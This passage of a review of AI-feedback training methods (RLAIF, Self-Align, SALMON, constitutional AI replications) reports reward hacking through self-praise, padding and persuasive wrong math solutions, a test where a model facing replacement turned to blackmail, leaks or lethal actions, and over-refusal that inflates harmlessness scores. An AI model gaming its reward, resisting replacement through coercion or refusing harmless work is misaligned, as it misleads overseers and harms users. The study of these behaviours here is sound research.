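The researchers corrected for length because both trained policies had learned to write longer summaries. These averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the SFT model. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. This lowered the AI-labeled policy's win rate against SFT on summaries from 71% to 59%, so more than half of its lead over an even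 split was associated with length. The same was true of the human-labeled policy. The correction barely changed the comparison between the two trained policies, because their summaries were almost equally long. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect and say that training all policies to write at a similar length would be better.

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two are equal, but it is fair to read them as equal to within a few points. If a comparison rests on 500 inputs, a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 54%. The study's repeats vary by about as much, with human-labeled summaries beating SFT at equal length 61% of the time in the main comparison and 67% in a later one.

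Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries side by side. The human-labeled policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as saying the writer was 20 when the post gave no age. The AI-labeled policy wrote more run-on sentences and also made factual errors. In one example that the paper uses to show the AI-labeled policy's strengths, a teenager has bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, but the summary gives the price of the computer as 7,000 kr. The team did not count how often these problems occurred.

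The two policies did differ significantly on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from SFT. After correcting for length, the gap was slightly wider, with 91% for AI labels and 78% for human labels.

The AI labels may have been better than the human ones, but the human labels were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced them with little guidance on what "harmful" meant, and Google's raters then judged the trained models' responses by their own standard. PaLM 2 had agreed with the crowdworkers on only 72% of harmlessness pairs. If Google's raters would have agreed with PaLM 2 on many of the rest, the AI-labeled policy had an advantage that new human labels collected under Google's instructions might have removed.

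A harmlessness rate also doesn't measure whether the answer was useful, so a model that declined every request would score close to 100%. The survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 follow-up whose developers found that basic RLAIF made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct. They responded by combining AI and human feedback.

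### A labeler no larger than the policy

In the main runs the labeler was much bigger than the policy, so distillation could explain some of the improvement. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy, as the labeler. Raters preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeler. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and both figures were 59% for summaries of equal length.

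This is good evidence that the improvement did not need a stronger model. As Google's researchers say, it does not show that a model can improve itself. The labeler was the instruction-tuned XS, while the policy started from an XS that the team had fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Neither model wrote the summaries in the training pairs, which OpenAI's researchers had generated with their own models.

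The result is surprising because XS's labels matched human verdicts only 62.7% of the time. One explanation is that many of its wrong labels were close to 0.5. When the order of the two responses decides XS's verdict, swapping them reverses it, and the two scores average to about 0.5. Such labels have very little effect on the reward model, so it learns mostly from the clearer ones. A reward model trained on XS's labels reached 66.4% accuracy, slightly higher than XS itself, although the two figures may come from different samples.

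Lee and colleagues believed that closer agreement with people produces better policies, and they tested this in one experiment. They trained one policy on labels that PaLM 2 Large produced with a short prompt (76.1% agreement) and another on labels it produced with a detailed prompt and reasoning (78.0%). Raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length, which is a large effect for two points of agreement. But the first policy beat SFT 63% of the time, while a policy trained on much worse labels from PaLM 2 XS beat SFT 68% of the time. At equal length, those two policies did equally well against SFT. Raters may have been stricter in some sessions than in others, but agreement clearly did not determine the outcome, which fits what Raychev and colleagues later found with creative writing. Lee and colleagues warn that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

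### Direct rewards from the judge

In the standard method, the judge works only before RL begins, when it labels the pairs for the reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. Each time the policy writes an answer, the judge rates it from 1 to 10, and the rating becomes the reward.

A judge that simply named a number would give many answers the same score. The researchers instead take the probability of each number from 1 to 10, rescale the ten probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compute the expected score:

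$$s(x\mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,c)$$

where $c$ is the input, such as a Reddit post, and $x$ is the answer. They then rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose the judge gives a summary a 50% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9. The expected score is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is

$$2 \times \frac{7.7 - 1}{9} - 1 \approx 0.49$$

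A second summary has a 30% chance of scoring 6, a 50% chance of 7 and a 20% chance of 8. Its most likely score is also 7, but its expected score is 6.9 and its reward is about 0.31, so the policy can learn from the difference between the two summaries' rewards.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, summaries from direct RLAIF beat the SFT model's 74% of the time. When the same judge was used through a reward model, the win rate was 68%. Raters preferred the direct version 60% of the time in a head-to-head comparison. At equal length, its win rates fell to 65% against SFT and 56% head to head. On helpfulness, the conference slides give direct RLAIF a 66% win rate over SFT, compared with 63% for the standard method. The starting policy in that test was the instruction-tuned XS itself, so the model improved using its own ratings.

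Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF works better because the reward model loses some of the judge's information. Another likely reason is that a general-purpose judge was never fitted to a fixed set of answers, so it may judge more reliably than a reward model as the policy drifts. The drawback is that direct RLAIF takes a lot of computation, because the judge must run on every answer the policy samples. This can mean around a million calls in a single training run, so the team used its smallest model.

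Reward hacking can occur even without a reward model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with far more capable models. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge saw the question and the visible solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. The researchers used an answer key only for measurement.

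The policy was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better. After that, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's votes became less and less related to whether an answer was right. The decline came sooner with an even weaker judge. At its best, the policy solved 72.6% of held-out problems, compared with 77.3% for one trained on the answer key. A developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and would probably train past that point.

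Kenton and colleagues got better results by adding a critic. They trained the same policy to also write critiques of the solutions, with a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critiques needed a word limit because the judge was biased toward long text. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

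Lee and colleagues judged only finished policies, so their experiment cannot show whether direct RLAIF on summaries would also have led to hacking with more training. Mathematics may also be easier to hack than summarization, because a persuasive solution can have a wrong answer. But given the Gemini experiment, it is risky to assume that a judge that is safe to train against in a short run will stay safe in a long one.

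### The cost estimate

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. For the AI side they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 had done their own labeling. An average prompt for a summary pair, with the detailed preamble, came to 830 tokens, and the reasoning to 61. At $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, with both orders, the price per pair was

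$$2 \times \Big(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\Big) \approx \$0.06$$

Google's researchers estimated the cost of human labeling from the list price of Google Cloud's labeling service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words, so each pair would cost $0.67 to label, about 11 times the cost with GPT-4. Labeling all 92,858 of OpenAI's summary pairs would cost roughly $5,600 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people.

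The estimate leaves out the cost of training the human raters, the higher fees of experts, and the work of setting up the AI labeler. It also prices human labor by the word, which understates its cost on hard questions, where people have to think or look something up. AlpacaFarm's saving had been larger, at twenty-five to fifty times, with cheaper prompts and different crowdworkers.

The price gap between human and AI labels has since grown. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human preference label at between $1 and more than $10, and an AI label at under one cent, less than a hundredth as much. It describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased. Which tasks each is better for is, according to the book, still unsettled.

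### How far the parity extends

Lee and colleagues briefly mention a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, on which neither AI nor human labels meaningfully improved on SFT once they corrected for length. The claim of parity therefore rests on three tasks where preference training was already known to work, though this result isn't evidence against AI labels in particular. Two of the tasks involve short conversations, and the third involves summaries of a few dozen words. All the results come from a single round of training with the smallest PaLM 2 model. The researchers left open what would happen if the policy generated new pairs for the labeler and trained again.

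The closest thing to a replication supports them on summaries and not on conversation. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, working at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, drew on the same two sources, OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's conversations. They used GPT-4o as the labeler and trained with DPO. The win rates of the resulting models were:

| Training labels | Summaries | Conversation |
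|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| Human | 60.2% | 55.7% |

GPT-4o is a stronger model than PaLM 2 Large, so the 6.5-point gap on conversation is unlikely to come from a weak labeler. Prompting might explain it. Lee and colleagues tested about ten prompts per task against human labels and kept the best, while Xu and colleagues deliberately did no fine-grained tuning of their prompts because, they reasoned, a company that trains models for clients may not be allowed to read the clients' data. DPO could also matter, since it has no separate reward model to even out inconsistent labels. Whatever the cause, whether AI feedback matches human feedback on conversation seems to depend on the setup.

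Reviews still tend to report the original result without this qualification. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares the textbook's title, cites Lee and colleagues for the finding that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue, though it adds that the outcome depends on how closely the AI's preferences match human ones and how the AI's bias affects the trained model.

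Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on a mixture of AI and human labels, which should work better than either alone if the two contain different errors. The policy trained with the mixture beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels only, and it won 48% of direct comparisons between the two. Neither difference was significant. At equal length the mixture looked slightly worse, at 61% against 67%. They suggested that other approaches might work, such as training on AI labels first and refining with human ones, or using far more AI labels than human labels.

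The mixture likely failed in part because it treated every label as equally trustworthy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) models the two sources separately. It defines an AI labeler as biased if the labeler's probability of preferring one answer differs from that of human raters. More labels from a biased labeler make the estimate of the AI's preferences more precise, but don't bring it closer to what people prefer.

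Xu and colleagues got better results from mixing AI and human labels by choosing which pairs people should label. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then ranked all the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. Strong agreement usually meant GPT-4o was right. Where the reward model strongly disagreed, the label was probably a mistake, so the method reversed it. People labeled pairs from the uncertain region in between, and the cycle repeated with a new reward model. With human labels on 6–7% of the pairs, the corrected dataset was about as accurate as a fully human-labeled one, and models trained on it did better than those trained on either GPT-4o's labels or the full set of human labels.

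## Training from written principles with few human examples: Self-Align and SALMON

Google's labeler used a short task description, and changing its wording made little difference. A group at IBM Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst gave written principles a much larger role. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (May 2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues trained an assistant called Dromedary from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. They wrote 16 principles and a handful of examples instead of collecting thousands of human labels. Their method, Self-Align, uses only SFT. In October the group added RL with SALMON, a method in which the reward model takes a list of principles as input when it scores an answer.

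Neither method uses a stronger model as a teacher. In Self-Align, LLaMA writes both the questions and the answers, and in SALMON, the model being trained also compares its own answers. These results are therefore unlikely to come from distillation, which explains much of what Alpaca and Vicuna could do.

### How Self-Align builds an assistant

To produce questions in the first stage, the team prompted LLaMA to write more instructions like the 175 that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. To add harder questions, the researchers wrote 20 seed questions, each of a type that a language model can't answer or may get wrong, such as those about future events, legal matters or current conditions. LLaMA proposed topics for each type, then wrote new questions from combinations of type and topic. It produced 267,597 general prompts and 99,121 of the harder kind.

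In the second stage, LLaMA answers its own questions. Because LLaMA is a base model, the researchers had to show it the behavior they wanted, so they put the same 16 numbered principles and five worked examples before every question. In each example, the assistant lists the principles that apply in a line of "internal thoughts" before it answers. In one, the user asks who the US president is in 2025, and the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks principles 3 (be helpful), 7 (admit what it doesn't know) and 12 (its knowledge is dated). LLaMA then continues the pattern with the new question. After filtering out poor answers, the team had 258,878 question-answer pairs.

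The researchers brainstormed the principles themselves, with ideas from constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. Only a few are about ethics. The assistant should steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics (rule 1) and give both sides of a controversy (rule 14). Others are more like tips for better answers, such as reasoning step by step (rule 13) or reciting relevant passages from Wikipedia (rule 8). Rule 15 is a statement that the assistant can write poems, stories and code.

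The third stage, principle engraving, fine-tunes LLaMA on the questions and answers alone, without the rules, examples or internal thoughts. The model learns to answer as if the introduction were in its prompt, which saves about 1,800 tokens per question. Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA with the full introduction.

The engraved model's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. The brevity may have come from the second stage, where the introduction took up so much of LLaMA's limited context that the team capped answers at 256 tokens. To fix both problems, the researchers added a fourth stage, verbose cloning. They gave the engraved model a new prompt describing it as a specialist in extensive and detailed answers, and collected 358,777 longer responses. They then fine-tuned the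 LLaMA base model on these responses to produce the final Dromedary.

### One question through the four stages

The paper's published prompts and outputs make it possible to follow a question about the weather from start to finish:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Writing questions | One of the 20 seeds asks what the weather is like in New York, as an example of a question that needs real-time information. |
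| Answering by the rules | One of the five worked examples asks about the weather. The internal thoughts pick rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 9 (no real-time information). The answer admits to having no live data and suggests a forecast website. |
| Principle engraving | LLaMA trains on answers written in this pattern, without the rules or thoughts. |
| Verbose cloning | The engraved model answers again, with a prompt that asks for long responses and suggests adding historical context or other perspectives. |

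When the researchers asked the finished Dromedary about the weather in New York that day, it replied that New York is the most populous city in the United States and gave its population and land area. It didn't mention the weather or say that it had no access to a forecast. LLaMA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003 did worse in one respect, because each invented a forecast. Vicuna correctly said that it had no real-time information.

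Dromedary seems to have applied rule 8, on reciting Wikipedia, when it should have applied rule 9. New York has a Wikipedia article, and the harder questions in training had relied heavily on rule 8. The verbose prompt's request for background probably made the mistake more likely.

Another of the five worked examples asks who Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, is. The example assistant says that it doesn't have information about every person and asks for more context. The finished Dromedary answered that Sun was born in 1966 and was a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It therefore failed on questions from two of the five examples that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers describe such lapses as occasional and warn against treating the method as a definitive guardrail. But the rules and examples had covered these questions almost word for word, which suggests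 that fine-tuning on the answers teaches their general style more reliably than the rules behind them.

### Choosing rules before answering

In Self-Align, the model is given all the rules and picks the relevant ones before it begins its answer, whereas in constitutional AI it applies a principle only after it has answered. Sun and colleagues argue that self-critique needs a model already trained with RLHF, but that Self-Align can start from a base model because base models can continue a pattern of worked examples.

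This approach limits the number of rules because they all have to fit into the prompt. Sun and colleagues counted at least 58 rules in the constitution that Anthropic used for Claude by 2023. A critique method can handle a list of that length because it uses one rule at a time, but LLaMA's prompt had little room left after 16 rules and five examples.

Self-Align also has no step that checks whether the answer followed the chosen rules. In one of the paper's hand-picked demonstrations, a user asks the assistant to share something positive it experienced that day. The rules the assistant chooses in its internal thoughts include rule 4, which is to assess whether the question is valid. It answers that it has no sensors to perceive the world, then claims that it has helped many people that day. In another demonstration, the assistant chooses rule 10, which is to ask for clarification, but doesn't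 ask for any. A critique afterwards might have caught both mistakes.

### Dromedary's results

Dromedary's most striking result was on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat false claims. It scored 69% on the multiple-choice version, higher than GPT-4 and a record at the time. But Sun and colleagues used a modified scoring method, in which they showed Dromedary each candidate answer separately and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". The figures for GPT-4 came from OpenAI, so some of the lead may come from the scoring method.

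Dromedary was less impressive when the models had to write their own answers. Its answers were truthful 72% of the time, and both truthful and informative 61% of the time. LLaMA scored lower (57% and 53%), but Vicuna scored 84% on both measures with a fifth as many parameters.

A second benchmark, HHH Eval, asks a model to pick the better of two answers. It has about 50 pairs in each of four categories:

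| Category | LLaMA 65B | Alpaca 65B | Dromedary before verbose cloning | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement over LLaMA was in harmlessness, where Dromedary gained 20 points, or about ten pairs. In the sample conversations, Dromedary refused to explain how to steal from a grocery store and listed reasons not to, while Alpaca gave tips. Honesty rose by two points, or a single pair, although several of the 16 rules are about admitting ignorance.

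GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the questions from the Vicuna team's own evaluation. It rated Dromedary above Alpaca and text-davinci-003, but not above ChatGPT or Vicuna. For this test the researchers added two sample conversations to Dromedary's prompt, which improved its answers. Dromedary did best on questions that require reasoning, such as coding and math, where its size probably helped. It did worse on roleplay, writing, common sense and general knowledge, which need a well-organized answer.

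Verbose cloning improved the written answers but lowered scores on several multiple-choice tests, an effect the researchers called the "verbose tax". The evidence from HHH Eval is weak because the overall score fell by two points, or about four pairs out of 200, and almost all of the drop was in the "other" category. On TruthfulQA's written answers, verbose cloning lowered truthfulness from 74% to 72% but raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 57% to 61%. Sun and colleagues left explaining the tax to future work.

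### SALMON's reward model

An ordinary reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input, so its scoring standard is fixed once training ends. Constitutional AI has the same limitation, because its principles guide the judge that labels the pairs of answers but are not part of the reward model's input. In SALMON, Sun and colleagues add the principles to that input, so changing their text changes the scores.

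The SALMON researchers began with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and fine-tuned it with an improved version of Self-Align, which had 17 principles and six worked examples. This model then wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and judged each pair separately under ten principles, such as being concise, ethical or specific. As at Google, the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to the two choices and averaged them over both orders of the answers. Because the principles covered helpfulness and honesty as well as harm, the researchers didn't need to start from a model that RLHF had already made helpful.

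The next step turns these judgments into training data for the reward model. For each prompt, the researchers drew a random subset of the principles and replaced some of them with their opposites. The opposite of the rule on conciseness, for example, tells the assistant to avoid directly answering the question. Each training example contains the prompt, the answers and the chosen principles, and the principle with the largest gap in scores decides which answer wins. If $s_i(A)$ and $s_i(B)$ are the two answers' scores under principle $i$, then

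$$d_i = s_i(A) - s_i(B), \qquad i^{*} = \arg\max_i |d_i|$$

and answer A wins if $d_{i^*}$ is positive. If the deciding principle is a negated one, the result is reversed. The paper's appendix works through a case with three principles, of which "Ethical" is negated:

| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | Normally favors | Favors in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A, by 1 | A, by 1 |
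| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | B, by 2 | A, by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A, by 1 | A, by 1 |

The two answers' scores differ most under "Ethical". That principle is negated, so the less ethical answer, A, wins. B would have won under the ordinary version, even though both answers' scores add up to 11. The rule lets one large difference outweigh several small ones.

Rewarding unethical answers forces the reward model to use the principles. If every principle described a good answer, the reward model could learn what good answers generally look like and ignore the text. With negation, the same pair of answers can have opposite labels in different examples, so the reward model needs the text to predict the label. Sun and colleagues also found that negation taught the reward model to understand prohibitions, which they needed later.

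In the RL stage, the researchers used a different list of 14 principles and drew three at random for each prompt. They made the consistent reasoning principle more likely to be drawn for reasoning questions, and the ethical principle more likely for provocative ones. PPO then trained the policy to score well under the drawn principles.

Changing the principles changed the reward model's judgments. When the researchers gave it principles about helpfulness, it matched Anthropic's human labels on 72.1% of helpfulness pairs and 64.1% of harmlessness pairs. With principles about harm, the figures were 59.2% and 71.2%. But the principles hardly made it more accurate, since an earlier version trained only on existing preference datasets, with no principles, had already reached 71.8% on helpfulness and 70.3% on harmlessness.

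The researchers illustrate the effect by sampling 64 answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. In one example, a user asks for a hacking forum on the dark web. The top answer under the helpful principles warns against illegal hacking and recommends websites that teach cybersecurity, while the top answer under the harmless principles is a short refusal.

### Rules against reward hacking

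In early runs, the policy's score rose through three behaviors that didn't improve its answers. It offered general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answer at the end, and added unnecessary teaching material, such as a second worked example after a math problem. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle against each behavior, such as a rule that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response, and added these principles to the reward model's input. They collected no fresh labels, kept the same reward model, and report that the rules were very effective.

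They also tested the rule against self-praise directly. They took Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and added a few sentences, evidently to the worse answer, claiming that the response was helpful, accurate, safe and very detailed. The table shows how often each judge still picked the answer that people had preferred:

| Judge | Original pairs | With self-praise added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on preference datasets only | 71.8% | 56.3% |
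| SALMON reward model, helpful principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON reward model, with rules against hacking | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Dromedary-2 before RL, asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4% | 20.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so at 17.3% the reward model was usually choosing an answer because it contained self-praise. Adding the rules raised its accuracy to 89.8%. This is higher than on the original pairs because the self-praise had become a clue to which answer was worse.

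SALMON's own training seems to have created much of the weakness that the rule repaired, since the version trained only on preference datasets was far less easily fooled. The last row suggests that the weakness came from Dromedary-2 before RL, which labeled the new training pairs and was almost as susceptible to self-praise as the reward model trained on its labels.

Adding a written rule is an easy fix, but someone has to notice the problem first. The researchers found all three habits by reading the policy's answers, and each was easy to see and to describe in a sentence. In Google DeepMind's later experiment with Gemini, the policy learned to write persuasive but wrong solutions to math problems. A rule to reward only correct solutions would have done little good, since the judge couldn't distinguish them from wrong ones.

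### Dromedary-2's results

The main comparison was with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained from the same base model with human feedback. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers out of 10. On AlpacaEval, it compares them with those of text-davinci-003, and the score is the win rate:

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| Dromedary-2 70B | 7.37 | 88.3% |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.13 | 89.0% |
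| Dromedary-2 70B before RL | 6.91 | not reported |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.88 | 92.7% |

Dromedary-2 beat Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench, by about 7.4 to 6.9, but lost on AlpacaEval. The abstract's claim that it significantly surpasses Llama 2 Chat on various benchmarks is true but omits the AlpacaEval loss. Dromedary-2 had already matched Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench before any RL, so SALMON was responsible only for the lead.

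It is hard to know how much of that lead came from the principles, because the researchers also rewarded answers for being in the language of the question and for being long. The length bonus was 5 times the number of tokens in the answer divided by 1,024, so a 600-token answer received about 2.9 points and a 200-token answer about 1.0. If the reward model's scores were on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, this two-point difference would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers an 88% chance of being judged better. For reasoning questions, the researchers replaced the length bonus with a small length penalty.

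Sun and colleagues explain that they added the length bonus because their AI judge sometimes struggled to recognize the more helpful answer, and because both users and well-trained assistants prefer longer answers. But GPT-4 graded both chat benchmarks, and Hugging Face had found GPT-4 heavily biased against short answers. The paper has no run without the length bonus, and none that uses the reward model without principles. The gain of 0.46 points on MT-Bench could therefore come from the principles, the length bonus, the existing preference data, or all three.

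Length is a less likely explanation for the results on other tests. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Dromedary-2 scored 66.3% when it reasoned step by step, compared with 52.2% for Llama 2 Chat and 57.7% for the base model. The researchers had added 7,500 math problems to the RL prompts, which may have helped with reasoning. On coding, Dromedary-2 scored 40.6%, compared with 35.0% for Llama 2 Chat and 31.5% for the base model. On a multilingual test, it scored 64.3, about the same as the base model's 63.5, while Llama 2 Chat scored 27.9, so Dromedary-2 led there because it kept an ability that Meta's training had damaged.

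The paper also tests whether different principles produce different assistants. Sun and colleagues briefly trained the Llama 2 base model with three separate lists of principles, on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and measured the results on HHH Eval. Each list raised the score in its own category by two or three points, but with about 50 pairs per category, that is only one or two more correct choices. The helpful and harmless lists also lowered the overall score from 0.86 to 0.84.

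The researchers also tried to reduce Llama 2 Chat's tendency to refuse harmless questions by training it with only principles about helpfulness. The paper describes the method as proven to reduce false refusals, but the result it reports is a rise in MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.95, and MT-Bench doesn't measure refusals.

### How little human supervision

Sun and colleagues describe Dromedary as trained from scratch with fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, made up of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five examples. Alpaca, by comparison, used 52,000 answers from a stronger model. The Dromedary count excludes the prompt for verbose cloning, 910 question-answer pairs adapted from the Vicuna project to teach the model its identity, and the two sample conversations in the GPT-4 test. These omissions make little difference, and the claim is essentially fair for Dromedary.

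The claim is weaker for Dromedary-2. In the paper's comparison of human supervision, Sun and colleagues list six demonstrations and zero preference labels, compared with 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference labels for Llama 2 Chat. The zero refers only to labels collected for the project. Before training the reward model to apply principles, the researchers trained it on 160,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and 160,000 from Stanford Human Preferences. Most of its accuracy came from this earlier training, as its test scores showed. SALMON relied on human labels for helpfulness, as Constitutional AI had, but it reused existing labels.

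Dromedary-2 also used existing prompts, whereas Dromedary had used synthetic ones. The fine-tuning stage used about 150,000 of them, including 90,000 that ChatGPT users had typed and shared online. The researchers discarded the answers, but they took the sixth worked example from Vicuna's code to teach the model to open with an overview, go into detail and end with a summary. This was the closest the project came to learning from another assistant. The researchers say the improved examples led to better answers even without verbose cloning.

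The best evidence for training from scratch is therefore Dromedary-2's score before RL. At that point the model had learned from written rules, six examples and its own answers, without any preference labels, and it equaled Llama 2 Chat on MT-Bench. But even this result depends on a single AI grader. Both papers leave human evaluation to future work.

It is also unclear how much the principles contributed. The first paper doesn't compare the 16 rules with a shorter or different list, or with the five examples alone. The examples might account for most of the effect, since they show LLaMA what a polite, careful assistant sounds like. Sun and colleagues suggest adding and removing rules as a follow-up. They also say that a wider group should help write the rules, because a few researchers can't anticipate every situation or speak for every community.

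### Principle-reading reward models since 2023

The idea of steering a model with short principles spread quickly, and UltraFeedback's builders borrowed it to make the dataset's answers more varied. SALMON's reward model was harder to build on. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that the SALMON team had released Dromedary-2 but not the reward model's weights or synthetic training data, and that nobody had systematically tested whether such a model could follow principles it hadn't seen in training.

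To measure this, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 of them aside for a benchmark. Ten language models wrote answers, and four strong models ranked the answers by how well they followed a given principle. The researchers kept 1,002 rankings that two human annotators both approved. Existing reward models did poorly. The team's own model, which writes out its reasoning before it scores a group of answers, did much better on the new principles. But other AI judges produced the benchmark rankings and people only checked them, so biases shared by all the judges could have survived.

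*RLBFF* (2025) takes a similar approach with human labels. Its training data contains 1,414 distinct principles. Its benchmark has 487 pairs of answers that differ on a specific point, such as whether key information is missing. The benchmark includes only judgments on which all three human annotators agreed.

The wording of the principles matters more than whether a judge has any. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), language models judged answers only slightly more accurately when they used principles they had written themselves. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles and kept only those that led it to the right verdict. With these principles, one judge's accuracy on difficult chat questions was 68.0%, compared with 64.0% with its own. Finding these better principles required knowing the right answers in advance.

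SALMON drew most of its principles at random, which Sun and colleagues called a limitation because the best principle depends on the question. Much later work has moved toward criteria written for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the question, and a rubric adapts it to that question. Some systems now go further. In *AdaPRA* (2026), the judge assesses the whole course of an AI agent's work on a data science task and can revise the rubric it receives.

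The recent method closest to Self-Align comes from *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. The researchers gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification of how it should behave, which the model used to invent ethical dilemmas, write a rubric for each, and grade its own answers. In one test, the model is in charge of a company's email and is told that it is about to be replaced. It resorted to blackmail, leaks or lethal actions in 79.1% of cases before training, and in 3.8% after supervised fine-tuning on its own best answers. Unlike Dromedary, Qwen was already a finished assistant when training began.

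Zhang and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that the Dromedary paper had left for later, training the model with several versions of the specification. Listing only the titles of the principles worked less well than explaining them. A version with only safety principles reduced misbehavior the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Explaining the values behind the principles worked about as well as adding more detailed rules.

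General principles alone were not enough in RL. With a reward based only on the specification, the model's score for carrying out harmful requests rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When the researchers multiplied this reward by a rubric-based reward, the score fell to 14.9.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues bears on Self-Align's removal of the internal thoughts before fine-tuning. They kept the model's reasoning in the SFT data, and the trained model reasoned about the specification before it answered. When they switched this reasoning off, misbehavior in the email test rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. The untrained model's rate without reasoning was 84.0%, so training still helped when the model answered without reasoning. But much of the benefit depended on the model working through the principles each time, which Dromedary was not trained to do.

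## Open replications of constitutional AI

Self-Align kept Anthropic's idea of written principles but replaced the procedure. Two other groups each rebuilt half of the original procedure. In July 2023, Yang and colleagues, at Meta and two University of California campuses, re-implemented the stage in which a model compares two answers by a written principle. They used it as a baseline for their own method, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, published in February 2024, gives a recipe, with code and data, for the other half, critique and revision.

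Neither group's own method uses an AI judge. Yang and colleagues tested one and found that it was wrong about harm more often than right, and Hugging Face never built one.

### An AI judge that did worse than chance

Yang and colleagues closely followed the second stage of Anthropic's constitutional AI. They took just over 40,000 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had a LLaMA base model write two replies to each. The same model then judged each pair by one of Anthropic's 16 scoring instructions and produced a soft label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then ran PPO, using AlpacaFarm's code.

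Yang and colleagues ran their replication twice, using LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to produce the replies and labels. Both runs trained the 7-billion-parameter model, so the second involved some distillation. Anthropic had used a model of about 52 billion parameters. It had also shown its judge worked examples, which Yang and colleagues left out because RLCD doesn't use any. They started training from a base model without fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic started from a model that had already been through critique and revision.

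The researchers then tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs of replies that people had labeled for Anthropic. On helpfulness, the reward models picked the same reply as people 60.6% of the time with the smaller judge and 66.2% with the larger one. On harmlessness, the figures were 35.6% and 45.7%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

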